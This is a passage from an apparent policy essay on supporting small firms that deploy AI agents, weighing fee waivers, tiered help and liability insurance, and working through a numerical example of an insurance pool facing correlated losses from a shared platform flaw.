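Fee waivers often do little for small firms. In 2025 the FDA's standard fee for a Class III application was about $540,000, and small companies paid a quarter of that. The discount of roughly $400,000 is about half of one per cent of the $75 million average cost in the survey that Rogers cites. Most of the money goes on evidence, delay and staff. The registration fee would probably be the smallest item for agents too, so public money would do more good if it were spent on free classification tools and a helpline than on fee waivers.

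Kaplow's argument also counts against the government paying for everything. If a yearly test were free, a firm would have little reason to give up authority its agent hardly uses. Small firms could get free help with paperwork in every tier but still pay a charge that grows with their agents' spending limits.

Insurance is harder to fix. Rogers suggests requiring firms with assets below a certain level to carry liability cover, so that insurers, who would bear the losses, have a reason to set safety conditions. But insurers are cutting back on AI cover, so the firms that most need it may be the least able to buy it.

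An insurance pool could help. Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing £100,000 through an agent. The expected annual loss is £1,000 per firm, or £1 million in all. If each firm pays an annual premium of £1,600, the pool can cover 16 losses a year and would run out of money in about one year in 40.

That result depends on the losses being unrelated, and losses from agents may not be. If the firms share a platform and an attacker finds a flaw in it, 100 of them could each lose £100,000 in the same week, and the pool would owe £10 million while holding £1.6 million. A pool would therefore need a government or a large reinsurer to cover losses above some level. Britain did this for terrorism in 1993 by backing a pool called Pool Re, after private insurers had stopped offering full cover. A pool for agents could charge less to members with low payment caps, because the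 caps limit how much a shared flaw could cost.
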